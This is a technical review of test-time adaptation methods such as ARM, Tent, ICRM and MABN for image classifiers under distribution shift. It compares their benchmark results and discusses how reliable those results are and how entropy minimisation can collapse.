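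ContextViT computes a new context token before every layer, since early layers represent local patterns and later ones more abstract concepts. ARM-BN also summarises the batch repeatedly inside the network, but it uses the summary to rescale activations. ContextViT instead supplies the summary as additional information, and doesn't need batch normalisation. Bao and Karaletsos tested the repeated tokens on photographs from wildlife cameras, treating each camera as an environment. For the largest of three pretrained models, a single context token raised accuracy on new cameras from 81.5% to 81.9%, and a token at every layer raised it to 82.9%. For the smallest model, nearly all of the gain came from the single token.

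## Does it beat models that do not adapt?

ARM usually beats ERM on the four image problems that its inventors put together, and by more in the worst environment than on average. Results on other researchers' benchmarks vary by problem. ARM-BN does well on images of cells and tissue but badly on one set of satellite photographs, and ARM-CML is slightly worse than ERM on the standard domain generalisation benchmark.

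### Four problems chosen for adaptation

Zhang and colleagues looked for problems on which adaptation had a chance to help.

| Problem | What the model recognises | Training environments | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 10 digits | 14 rotations | The same 14 rotations, new images |
| FEMNIST | 62 digits and letters | 262 writers | 35 other writers |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 kinds of object | 56 corruptions | 22 other corruptions |
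| Tiny ImageNet-C | 200 kinds of object | 56 corruptions | 22 other corruptions |

Rotated MNIST tests whether adaptation helps with rotations that are rare in the training data, but it doesn't test new environments. FEMNIST is closer to the handwriting product that motivated ARM, because all of its test writers are new.

In the two corruption problems, 20 of the 22 test environments use four types of corruption absent from training (impulse noise, motion blur, fog and elastic distortion), each at five severities. The other two are severe versions of corruptions that appear in training in milder form. The usual rules for these data sets forbid training on any corruptions, but here every method trains on 56 of them, so the scores are not comparable with most published ones.

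### The final results

The NeurIPS paper compares ARM, which uses both environment labels and test batches, with methods that use one or neither. ERM uses neither. Four other fixed methods use environment labels: one samples every environment equally often, one optimises for the worst group, and two learn invariant features. Two adaptive methods use test batches but no environment labels. BN adaptation recomputes the normalisation statistics of a conventionally trained network, and test-time training adapts a network by having it predict how images were rotated.

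Each cell below gives worst-case accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The second row shows the best result among the four fixed methods, chosen separately for each number.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
| Best fixed method with environment labels | 82.4 / 95.3 | 65.7 / 81.7 | 53.9 / 69.8 | 20.4 / 40.9 |
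| BN adaptation | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| Test-time training | 81.1 / 95.4 | 68.6 / 84.2 | 61.5 / 71.7 | 27.6 / 37.7 |
| ARM-CML | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |
| ARM-BN | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
| ARM-LL | 88.9 / 96.9 | 67.0 / 84.3 | 61.2 / 72.5 | 25.4 / 35.7 |

The best evidence for ARM is ARM-CML's result on FEMNIST. It averages 86.4% accuracy on writers not seen in training, against 79.1% for ERM, so it makes about a third fewer errors. It also beats every fixed method that uses environment labels and both of the other adaptive methods. ARM's lead over ERM in worst-case accuracy is larger on Rotated MNIST, but part of that lead comes from sampling the rare rotations more often.

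ARM beats ERM on all 12 worst-case scores in the table, but on only 10 of the 12 averages. On CIFAR-10-C, ARM-CML gains 7.1 points on the worst corruption but is about level with ERM on average (70.3% against 70.4%). On Tiny ImageNet-C, ARM-LL gains 5.1 points on the worst corruption but loses 6.2 on average, so most users would be better off with ERM. This pattern may be partly because Zhang and colleagues kept, for every method, the version of the model with the best worst-case accuracy on separate validation environments.

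Test-time training, which like ARM-LL adapts the network by gradient descent, shows the same trade-off on Tiny ImageNet-C. The methods that adapt through a summary or normalisation statistics all had a higher average than ERM there. The gradient methods did not show this trade-off on CIFAR-10-C. This may be because gradient steps at test time damaged the pretrained weights used for Tiny ImageNet-C, whereas the CIFAR-10-C networks were trained from scratch. The paper does not test this explanation.

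On each of the four problems, the best ARM method on each measure beats the best other method, by 0.2 to 6.5 points in worst-case accuracy and by 0.5 to 2.2 points in average accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write that ARM methods improve on all other methods in these comparisons, but not every ARM method does. ARM-BN's worst-case accuracy on FEMNIST, for example, is lower than that of BN adaptation. A developer who had to choose one method in advance would do best with ARM-CML, which never falls more than 0.1 points below ERM.

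The method that optimises for the worst group had a lower worst-case accuracy than ERM on three of the four problems, including 14.2% against 20.3% on Tiny ImageNet-C. Zhang and colleagues point out that its inventors had tested it on the same groups it trained on. It beat ERM on Rotated MNIST, the only one of the four problems where the training and test groups are also the same.

### How much three runs can show

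Every figure in the table is an average of only three training runs, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual two. ARM-CML's average accuracy on FEMNIST has a standard error of 0.3 points, so its 7.3-point lead over ERM is reliable. ARM-BN's worst-case accuracy on the same problem has a standard error of 3.2 points. Its interval is therefore about 14 points either way, too wide to give much evidence about whether ARM-BN helps the writer with the lowest accuracy.

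Worst-case accuracy on FEMNIST is also noisy because it depends on one writer out of 35, and the test writers average about 240 characters each. If a model's true accuracy on a writer with 240 characters is 64%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Repeating the training does not reduce this error, because the test characters stay the same.

### What changed between the preprint and the final paper

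The CIFAR-10-C results changed between versions by far more than their standard errors. The table again gives worst-case and average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | February 2021 preprint | Final paper |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.6 / 69.8 | 54.1 / 70.4 |
| BN adaptation | 62.5 / 79.4 | 60.6 / 70.9 |
| Test-time training | 66.6 / 75.6 | 61.5 / 71.7 |
| ARM-CML | 67.7 / 79.2 | 61.2 / 70.3 |
| ARM-BN | 71.1 / 80.9 | 61.7 / 72.4 |
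| ARM-LL | 66.9 / 75.7 | 61.2 / 72.5 |

ARM-BN's average was 11.1 points above ERM's in the preprint and 2.0 points above it in the final paper. ERM's average hardly changed, but every adaptive method's average fell by between 3 and 9 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to a substantial rewrite of the code, further tuning of both their own and earlier methods, and an effort to make results consistent across their computers and software versions. They don't report how much each of these contributed, but they released the code for the final results.

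ARM-BN's average lead over BN adaptation was 1.5 points in both versions. This suggests that whatever inflated the preprint's scores affected the two methods about equally, and that the small benefit of training for adaptation is more reliable than the large benefit over ERM. The worst-case figures give this weaker support, since ARM-BN's lead fell from 8.6 points to 1.1 between versions.

The ranking of the three ARM methods also changed between the preprint and the final paper. On FEMNIST, ARM-BN had the highest worst-case accuracy of the three in the preprint (72.6%) and the lowest in the final paper (64.5%). ARM-LL's average accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C fell from 44.2%, well above ERM, to 35.7%, well below it. On Rotated MNIST, the scores of all three changed by less than 2 points.

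ARM-BN's average on CIFAR-10-C fell by 8.5 points between the two versions, though its standard error was no more than 0.3 in either. Standard errors measure how much results vary when the same code is rerun, but here changes to the code and its settings had a much larger effect. A lead of one or two points reported by a single research group is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, even if the standard error is small.

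### Results on WILDS

WILDS is a harder test because its data sets come from real applications and its creators did not choose them to suit ARM. Zhang and colleagues tested only ARM-BN and BN adaptation on it. Macro F1, one of the measures for iWildCam, gives every species equal weight, however rare.

| Data set | Task | Measure | ERM | BN adaptation | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | Identify the treatment a cell received | Accuracy | 29.9% | 20.0% | 31.2% |
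| Camelyon17 | Find tumours in tissue | Accuracy | 70.3% | 88.6% | 87.2% |
| iWildCam | Identify animals in camera-trap photographs | Accuracy | 71.6% | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| | | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 13.8 | 23.2 |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Worst-case accuracy | 32.3% | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| | | Average accuracy | 53.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Worst-case correlation | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
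| | | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

On RxRx1, ARM-BN beats ERM by only 1.3 points, but that is larger than the reported uncertainties (0.4 points for ERM and 0.1 for ARM-BN). BN adaptation lost almost 10 points on the same images, so on this dataset adaptation helped only a network that had trained with it.

*RxRx1* (2023), the paper that describes this data set, compares two ways of removing the differences between experimental batches. Only AdaBN, which normalises each batch with its own statistics, generalised to new batches. The network probably also used AdaBN during training, since the paper reports that AdaBN made training converge faster. That would make it much closer to ARM-BN than to BN adaptation, and would explain why it generalised when BN adaptation scored poorly.

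The largest gain over ERM is ARM-BN's 16.9 points on Camelyon17, but BN adaptation gains slightly more. Adapting to the new hospital's images clearly helps, but I see no sign that training the model to adapt helps further. ERM's accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a reported uncertainty of 6.4 points, compared with 0.9 for ARM-BN.

On iWildCam, training for adaptation recovered most of the performance lost through BN adaptation, but ARM-BN still did not beat ERM. Its overall accuracy was close to ERM's, but its macro F1 was almost 8 points lower, so it did worse mainly on rarer species. Cameras in different places photograph different mixtures of animals, and recomputed statistics are known to work poorly when class proportions change.

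ARM-BN fails most clearly on FMoW, where it lost 7.7 points in the worst case and 11 on average, far more than BN adaptation lost. Zhang and colleagues report the result without explaining it. The cause may be normalisation rather than the use of context, because *Chaos Is a LADDER* reports gains on both FMoW and a version of iWildCam with a method that uses unlabelled test images but leaves the normalisation statistics fixed.

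On PovertyMap, ARM-BN's worst-case correlation has an uncertainty of 0.21, about five times its lead over ERM. Its overall correlation is 0.06 higher than ERM's, with uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.05 in the two values. Zhang and colleagues count neither difference as a significant improvement, and they conclude from WILDS as a whole that different problems need different methods.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the largest independent test of ARM, on the seven image data sets in DomainBed. They compared ERM with 13 other methods, including ARM-CML, holding out each environment in turn. They tried 20 random settings of the tuning parameters, such as the learning rate, for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

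A poor implementation is unlikely to explain ARM's results. Facebook Research's *DomainBed* (2020), the suite's code repository, credits the ARM code to a contributor called "zhangmarvin", presumably Marvin Zhang, ARM's first author.

The results depend on which of three rules the developer uses to choose among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out examples from the training environments, the second holds out a whole training environment at a time, and the third uses labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the third for reference but don't accept it as a valid benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last two columns leave out coloured MNIST, an artificial data set on which ARM does unusually well under two of the three rules.

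| Data for choosing settings | ERM | ARM | ERM, without coloured MNIST | ARM, without coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 66.6 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| Held-out training environment | 63.2 | 62.2 | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Test environment | 68.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 69.0 |

ARM scores lower than ERM under every rule, by 0.5 to 1.0 points when coloured MNIST is included and by 1.2 to 1.5 when it is not. Most of the gap comes from DomainNet, which contains pictures in six styles. Under the first rule, ARM scores 35.5% on DomainNet and ERM scores 40.9%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints the scores for each style, and ARM trails in all six, by 2.5 points on infographics, the smallest gap, and 8.4 on clip art, the largest. On the other five data sets, the two methods are within 2 points of each other.

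This result is unsurprising where the image alone determines the label, as it does in most of these data sets. But that explains a tie with ERM better than a loss to ERM of 5 points on DomainNet, where ARM-CML must have done some harm. Marginal transfer learning, the older adaptive method, came much closer to ERM on DomainNet (40.6%) and overall (66.2%).

How much ARM helps on Rotated MNIST depends on the set-up. DomainBed's version has six rotations with equal numbers of digits, and the test rotation is never seen in training. ERM scores 98.0% there and ARM 98.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' version, which has 14 rotations and few examples of some, ARM-CML raised the average from 93.6% to 96.3%. A fixed predictor has little room to improve when there is plenty of data for every rotation.

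Later papers often repeat these figures without rerunning ARM. *Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2023) lists ARM at 61.7% on the five data sets not based on MNIST, and so does the 2025 work that reprints the DomainNet scores. Both figures match the 2020 results to the decimal, so they add no evidence about ARM.

### New tests on cell images

The most favourable recent results come from microscopy, where images differ between laboratories and between experimental batches. Sanchez-Fernandez, Pinetz and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Domain Gap in Biomedical Imaging by In-Context Control Samples*, trained networks to recognise how a drug acts from images of treated cells. A conventional network was right 93.9% of the time on its training environments and 86.2% on new experimental batches. Networks trained to adapt were right 93.5% of the time on the new batches,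 avoiding nearly all of that drop in accuracy.

They also tried foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. These did not close the gap, even with a further correction for batch differences. So in this field, a stronger pretrained model has not made adaptation unnecessary.

*BatchBench* (Topf, Sanchez-Fernandez and Klambauer, October 2026) sets a harder task. The model must identify which of 2,000 compounds a cell received, using images from four laboratories that contributed no training images. Eight of the compounds are controls with strong effects and thousands of training images each. Another 293 come from a reference library and have about 80 training images each, and most of the rest have about 12. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

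| Method | Overall | 8 controls | 293 reference compounds | Remaining compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.5 | 46.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 17.0 | 46.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| CORAL (invariant features) | 20.1 | 50.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| AdaBN | 24.4 | 64.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Tent | 24.9 | 66.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| ARM-BN | 26.0 | 66.5 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

ARM-BN came first, beating the best fixed method by 5.9 points. It also beat a variant that uses images of untreated cells to stabilise the statistics (25.6%). Two of BatchBench's three authors helped invent that variant, so they had no obvious reason to favour plain ARM-BN.

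About 85% of ARM-BN's lead over ERM comes from the eight controls, which make up just over a third of the test images. On the 293 reference compounds, ARM-BN does no better than CORAL, a method that never adapts. It classifies about one in 250 images of the remaining compounds correctly, because correcting for a new laboratory's equipment does not teach the model what it failed to learn about rare compounds.

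Topf and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, without training it on such images. It identified 41 of 46,150 correctly, close to chance. This shows that the task needs specialised training, but not whether adaptation would help a large model that had been trained for it.

### Tests with large pretrained models

Results on ordinary pictures suggest the opposite. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares several recent methods on a range of pretrained networks and finds that the gains of competing methods often shrank to almost nothing, or became losses, when the network was already strong. This bears on ARM only indirectly, because the paper's examples are methods that do not adapt at test time and it presents a rival method that kept its gains. The finding fits the results on PACS, where information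 about an image's style added little to the largest models.

A method closer to ARM still benefited somewhat from context. *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2025) adjusts the model's predictions using the average features of the current batch, much as ARM-CML uses its summary. The complete method beat ERM by about 5.5 points. Of those, 3.5 came from an ensemble, which combines several models and uses no context, and the other 2 came from the context-aware part. Comparing the complete method only with ERM would therefore make the benefit of context look almost three times as large as it was.

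## Is training for adaptation needed, or is adapting at test time enough?

A developer can adapt a network at test time even if its training never included adaptation, and this often works well on corrupted photographs. But the developer has to choose by hand how the network should learn from unlabelled inputs, and a poor choice can ruin its predictions. Training the network to adapt can make the same adaptation more useful. In one comparison on photographs from wildlife cameras, adaptation raised accuracy by 3.7 points for a network trained to adapt and by 0.6 points for one that was not.

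### A second task that needs no labels

*Test-time training* adapts a network through a task whose labels can be generated from the input itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle, a task that needs no human labelling because the angle is already known.

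The network's early layers feed two branches, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the rotation angle, and training minimises the sum of their losses. For each test image, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies, takes ten gradient steps on the rotation loss to adjust the early layers, and then predicts the class. It discards the changes to the layers before the next image. An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, so it can learn from a whole stream of images.

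On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set, an ordinary network had an error of 17.4%. Adding the rotation task during training reduced this to 16.7%, and adapting at test time reduced it to 15.9%. Test-time adaptation therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

The method assumes that getting better at rotation also makes the network better at recognising objects. Let ℓ_m be the label loss and ℓ_s the rotation loss. A small step of size η down the gradient of ℓ_s changes the label loss by about

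−η × ∇ℓ_m · ∇ℓ_s.

The label loss falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and rises if they point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitably small step helps when the gradients agree and the losses are smooth and convex. Neural networks do not have convex losses, but across 75 sets of corrupted images, the agreement between the gradients still had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in test error.

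The assumption can fail, as it did for aeroplanes in one set of video frames. Test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Most of the aeroplane images had black margins on two sides, which revealed the angle of rotation. Without such a clue, even a person often cannot tell whether a photograph of an aeroplane in the sky is the right way up.

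*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation prediction with reconstructing hidden parts of an image, but a person still has to choose the task. ARM-LL instead learns a loss whose gradient tends to agree with the label loss's gradient, at least in the training environments. Zhang and colleagues suggest that test-time training and Tent might benefit from similar training.

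### Confidence in place of labels

Tent needs no second task. It minimises the *entropy* of the network's own predictions,

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Between two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99–1 prediction has 0.08 bits, so reducing entropy makes predictions more confident.

For each test batch, Tent recomputes the batch normalisation statistics and takes a gradient step on the normalisation layers' scales and shifts (γ and β), which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. By default, Tent makes its predictions for the current batch before taking this step, so the step affects only later batches.

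On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report an error of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the statistics, and entropy minimisation lowers the error by another 3 points.

Tent relies on the network's confident predictions usually being right. That was true on corrupted photographs, where predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. But if a network favours "2" for the looped shape, minimising entropy makes it more confident in "2", even when the writer means "a". ARM's objective rewards the network for using the writer's other characters to decide between the two, but the entropy objective does not.

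The assumption also failed when Wang and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits and used Tent to adapt it to photographs of house numbers. The network's error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### How entropy minimisation collapses

Gupta and colleagues compared Tent with ERM and ARM-CML for different numbers of context images. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | ERM | Tent, no context | Tent, 25 images | Tent, 100 images | ARM-CML, 100 images |
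|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2 | 94.1 | 88.0 | 94.3 | 95.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 81.8 | 89.4 | 59.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8 | 31.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 31.0 |

Entropy minimisation may contribute little to Tent's gain of more than 20 points on Camelyon17, since recomputing statistics alone reached 88.6% in the ARM paper. ARM-CML's low score there is also uncertain, since *Meta-DMoE* (Zhong, Chi and colleagues, 2022) reports 84.2% for the same method.

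Tent reduced the network's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C to 2.1%, not far above the 0.5% expected from guessing at random among the 200 classes.

For example, suppose a network gives four inputs scores of +1, +1, +1 and −1, where a positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. All four predictions are correct, and each has an entropy of 0.84 bits. Minimising entropy pushes each score away from zero. If the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to every score, three inputs push it up and one pushes it down, so it goes up. At a shift of +5, the scores are 6, 6, 6 and 4. The average entropy has fallen to 0.05 bits, but the network now assigns every input to class A and gets the fourth wrong.

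Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that is already most likely. To prevent this, they optimise parameters shared across a batch. The method then can't adjust each prediction separately, but as the example shows, it can still give every input in the batch the same answer.

Two features of Tiny ImageNet-C make this more likely. The network was already wrong on more than two thirds of the images, so making it more confident would often reinforce an error. A batch of 100 images can also contain at most half of the 200 classes. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) similarly finds that Tent needs larger batches on harder data sets such as CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C.

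The settings probably contributed too. Gupta and colleagues took ten entropy steps on every data set, while Tent's default is one. They did reset the network after each batch, so the damage did not build up over a long stream. In the ARM paper, recomputing the statistics without any entropy steps slightly improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C, which suggests that the entropy steps caused most of the damage.

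Later methods try to make the adaptation steps safer. EATA skips inputs whose predictions have high entropy, because adapting on them can reduce accuracy, as Xiao and Snoek note. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that SAR looks for parameters around which the entropy changes little. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that a model adapting online can still collapse into predicting only a few classes. In one of its tests on corrupted ImageNet photographs, Tent classified 1.5% of foggy images correctly and EATA 45.6%. The paper's own method stores one example of each class, regularly reclassifies them, and resets the network if too many receive the same label.

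*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse over the streams it tested on CIFAR-10-C, which has only ten classes. Tent helped more as the corruption became more severe, but it did worse than the unadapted network on some mild corruptions.

### Choosing the settings without labels

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the length of adaptation for every model and method it studied. With good settings, very simple methods could match sophisticated ones.

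A developer with no labels from the new environment cannot check which settings work there. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared ways of choosing settings without test labels against an oracle that used them. Even fairly reliable rules fell well short of the oracle, and the ranking of adaptation methods could change with the rule. Published scores tuned on test labels may therefore overstate what a user would get. Developers often use entropy in place of accuracy to choose settings, but *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) found that in medical image segmentation, entropy fluctuated too much between medical centres to be dependable.

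The mix of inputs also matters. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests adaptation on batches that contain only a few of the possible classes, and on streams in which the classes arrive one after another. A wildlife camera could produce such a stream if a herd of zebras stayed in front of it all afternoon.

ARM makes tuning easier because its training data already consist of labelled environments. The developer can hold some of them out, adapt the model to their inputs without the labels, and then use the labels to measure the result. A Tent user could do the same only with access to such data. With either method, the tuned settings may not work if the new environment differs greatly from the ones used for tuning.

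### Should a model be scored on the batch it adapts to?

ARM training adapts the model to a batch and computes the loss on the same batch. Wu, Chi and colleagues argue in *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (AAAI 2024) that this teaches the model to adapt to that one batch instead of to the environment it came from.

Zhang and colleagues use the same batch to adapt the model and to compute the training loss because adaptation uses no labels and because the released model also adapts on the inputs it must predict. Each training step also draws a new batch, so the model cannot simply specialise in one. The criticism is still partly right, because the ARM objective does not require the adapted parameters to work on inputs outside the batch.

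If a network with batch normalisation were trained on images that belong to the context batch and then used on images outside it, it would face a mismatch, mainly when the context is small. Suppose each image produces one activation a with variance σ², the images are independent, and the network subtracts the mean μ of the K images in the batch. For an image in the batch, a − μ has variance σ²(1 − 1/K), because the image's own activation pulls the mean towards it. For an image outside the batch, the variance is σ²(1 + 1/K), which is 18% larger at K = 12 but only 4% larger at K = 50.

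The better training setup depends on how the developer will use the model. If a handwriting service adapts its model to each page before reading it, training should adapt and score the model on the same batch. A wildlife camera might instead adapt once, to its first dozen photographs, and then classify thousands more. In that case, training should adapt the model to one set of images and score it on another. Wu and colleagues consider this second use more realistic, since adapting before every prediction can be impractical.

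### Two successors that separate the sets

Their remedy, MABN (Meta-Adaptive BN), trains in two stages. The first stage trains the whole network on pooled data, with the usual label loss plus a self-supervised loss. The self-supervised task, called BYOL, rewards the network for representing two altered versions of an image similarly.

The second stage freezes everything except γ and β. Each step draws two separate sets from one environment, an unlabelled support set S and a labelled query set Q:

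1. Adapt γ and β with a gradient step on the self-supervised loss for S.
2. Compute the label and self-supervised losses on Q with the adapted values.
3. Change the original γ and β so that the adapted values would have done better on Q.

MABN also keeps the normalisation statistics from training, because estimates from only a few images are unstable. In a new environment, it adapts to 12 images on iWildCam or 32 on the other data sets, then classifies the remaining images with the adapted network.

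Zhong and colleagues had already separated the two sets in Meta-DMoE, but their main concern was that a single model might not learn enough about many different environments. They train several *experts*, each on a different group of environments. For a new environment, every expert turns the unlabelled images into features, and a small transformer combines these into one target for each image. A separate student network takes one gradient step to bring its features closer to the targets, then makes the predictions. During training, the method leaves out the expert that learned from the current environment, so the student trains on environments unfamiliar to the remaining experts.

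The table compares both methods with ERM and with whichever ARM method did best on each measure. The last two rows are correlations and the rest are percentages.

| Data set and measure | ERM | Best ARM method | Meta-DMoE | MABN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, accuracy | 71.6 | 71.4 | 77.2 | 78.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 28.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.3 | 87.2 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
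| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 31.2 | 29.8 | 32.7 |
| FMoW, worst-case accuracy | 32.3 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 53.0 | 45.7 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| PovertyMap, worst-case correlation | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

MABN beats the best ARM method on seven of the eight measures and ties on the other, while Meta-DMoE beats it on six. Both also beat ERM on DomainNet, where ARM-CML did particularly badly. MABN scores 45.5% and Meta-DMoE 44.2%, against 40.9% for ERM. So meta-trained adaptation can succeed even on a benchmark with only six environments.

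The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARM because Zhong and colleagues ran the missing ARM baselines with the default settings in ARM's released code. Tuning might close part of the gap. The results also do not establish that a shared batch was the problem. MABN adds a self-supervised task, a separate first stage of training and fixed statistics, and Meta-DMoE adds several expert models. Neither paper reports a comparison that changes only whether the two sets are separate.

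Hiding the expert raised accuracy on iWildCam from 74.1% to 77.2%, but lowered macro F1 there from 35.1 to 34.0 and also lowered worst-case accuracy on FMoW. Increasing the number of experts from two to ten, with the same total amount of data, raised accuracy on iWildCam from 70.4% to 77.2%. But each expert has to process the unlabelled images, and adding a new one means retraining both the transformer and the student.

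The experts do have a practical advantage when data are private. A hospital could share a trained expert without sharing its scans, although the developer would still need other data to train the student.

### What practice adds

Wu and colleagues come closest to answering whether a model needs to be trained to adapt. The table shows their results on iWildCam, which all use the same self-supervised task. Where the network adapts, only γ and β change.

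| Training | Adapts at test time | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | No | 70.5% | 33.2 |
| First stage only | Yes | 71.1% | 33.9 |
| Both stages | No | 74.7% | 36.8 |
| Both stages | Yes | 78.4% | 38.3 |

Adaptation hardly helps without the second stage of training, but adds 3.7 points of accuracy and 1.5 of macro F1 after it. The second stage also improves the network by 4.2 points before any adaptation, which is more than half of the total gain. Some of that improvement may come from the ten extra passes of training rather than from training to adapt.

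Another test shows that the network adapts to the particular camera. Giving each camera the γ and β adapted for a different camera reduced accuracy to 72.4%, which is worse than not adapting.

The same paper helps to explain why Tent collapses. On these photographs, combining entropy minimisation with recomputed statistics reduced accuracy to 33.3%, with a macro F1 of only 0.8. Neither caused a collapse without the other, since entropy minimisation with fixed statistics reached 75.9% accuracy, as did the self-supervised loss with recomputed statistics. Running Tent after MABN, with the statistics fixed, gave the highest accuracy of all (79.7%), so a developer can combine trained and hand-designed adaptation.

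### Newer problems and pretrained networks

Researchers have since applied meta-training for unlabelled adaptation to other problems. *MVS-TTA* (2025) uses it to estimate depth from several photographs of the same scene. If the estimated depths are right, matching points in the photographs should look alike, which gives a loss that needs no labels. In training, the model takes a few steps on that loss, then learns from the true depths how to make those steps more useful. After release, it adapts to each new scene before estimating its depths, so, as in ARM, it adapts to the same data it makes predictions on. *MetaTPT* (2025) uses meta-learning to adapt the prompts of vision-language models, which connect images with text, at test time.

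It is unclear how much meta-training improves a strong pretrained network. Wu and colleagues tried one transformer, ViT-Base, on iWildCam. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with joint training to 74.9% with meta-training, and macro F1 rose from 33.8 to 35.1. With their usual network, a ResNet-50, accuracy rose by 7.9 points and macro F1 by 5.1. The two networks used different self-supervised tasks and adapted different layers, so the smaller gains may not be due to the transformer itself.

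Even the transformer's gain is hard to attribute to meta-training. For the ResNet-50, the joint-training score in this comparison is the score without test-time adaptation. If the same is true for the transformer, its 3.2-point gain combines the effects of meta-training and test-time adaptation. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* recommends testing adaptation on the most robust model available. A fair test of meta-training would start from such a model and compare how well it adapts with and without meta-training.

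## Is it better to attend to single examples than to average them?

ARM-CML averages the context images into one summary, although only a few of them may matter for a given prediction. *In-context risk minimisation* (ICRM) keeps the images separate, so the network can weight them differently for each prediction. Gupta and colleagues proposed it in 2023 and published the final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. With 100 context images, ICRM beat ARM-CML on all six image data sets they tested. On three of them, though, ICRM kept most or all of its advantage over ERM even without context images.

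### How ICRM works

ICRM uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A convolutional network turns each image into a vector, and a small 12-layer transformer processes the sequence of vectors. As in ARM, each training step uses labelled examples from a single environment. ICRM puts their inputs, without the labels, in a sequence x1, ..., xt and predicts each label from its own input and those before it.

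The loss for one sequence is

Σ_j ℓ( h(x_j; c_j), y_j ), with c_j = (x1, ..., x_(j−1)),

where h is the network, j runs from 1 to t, and the first context, c1, is empty. One sequence therefore trains the network on every context size from 0 to t − 1. After release, inputs from a new environment arrive one at a time, and each becomes context for the next. The weights stay the same.

The transformer combines the inputs through *attention*. It computes a query vector q for the current input, and a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i for each context input. The weight on context input i is

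w_i = exp(q · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j),

and the result is the weighted sum Σ_i w_i v_i. (This leaves out a scaling factor and the weight on the current input itself.) If all the products q · k_i are equal, the result is an ordinary average. But suppose one of 50 context characters has a product of 4 and the others have 0. That character gets 53% of the weight, compared with 2% in an average.

This flexibility requires more storage. With vectors of 128 numbers, a standard implementation keeps about 3,000 numbers for each context image, or 307,000 for 100 images. ARM-CML's summary on Rotated MNIST has 9,408 numbers, regardless of the context's size.

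### Context without answers

In few-shot prompting, the usual form of in-context learning, a language model receives examples with their answers, such as "France–Paris, Italy–Rome, Spain–", and continues the pattern. An ICRM context would contain only the countries.

Gupta and colleagues also trained a version whose context included the true labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent with 100 context images.

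| Data set | Measure | Unlabelled context | Labelled context |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Average | 87.8 | 87.9 |
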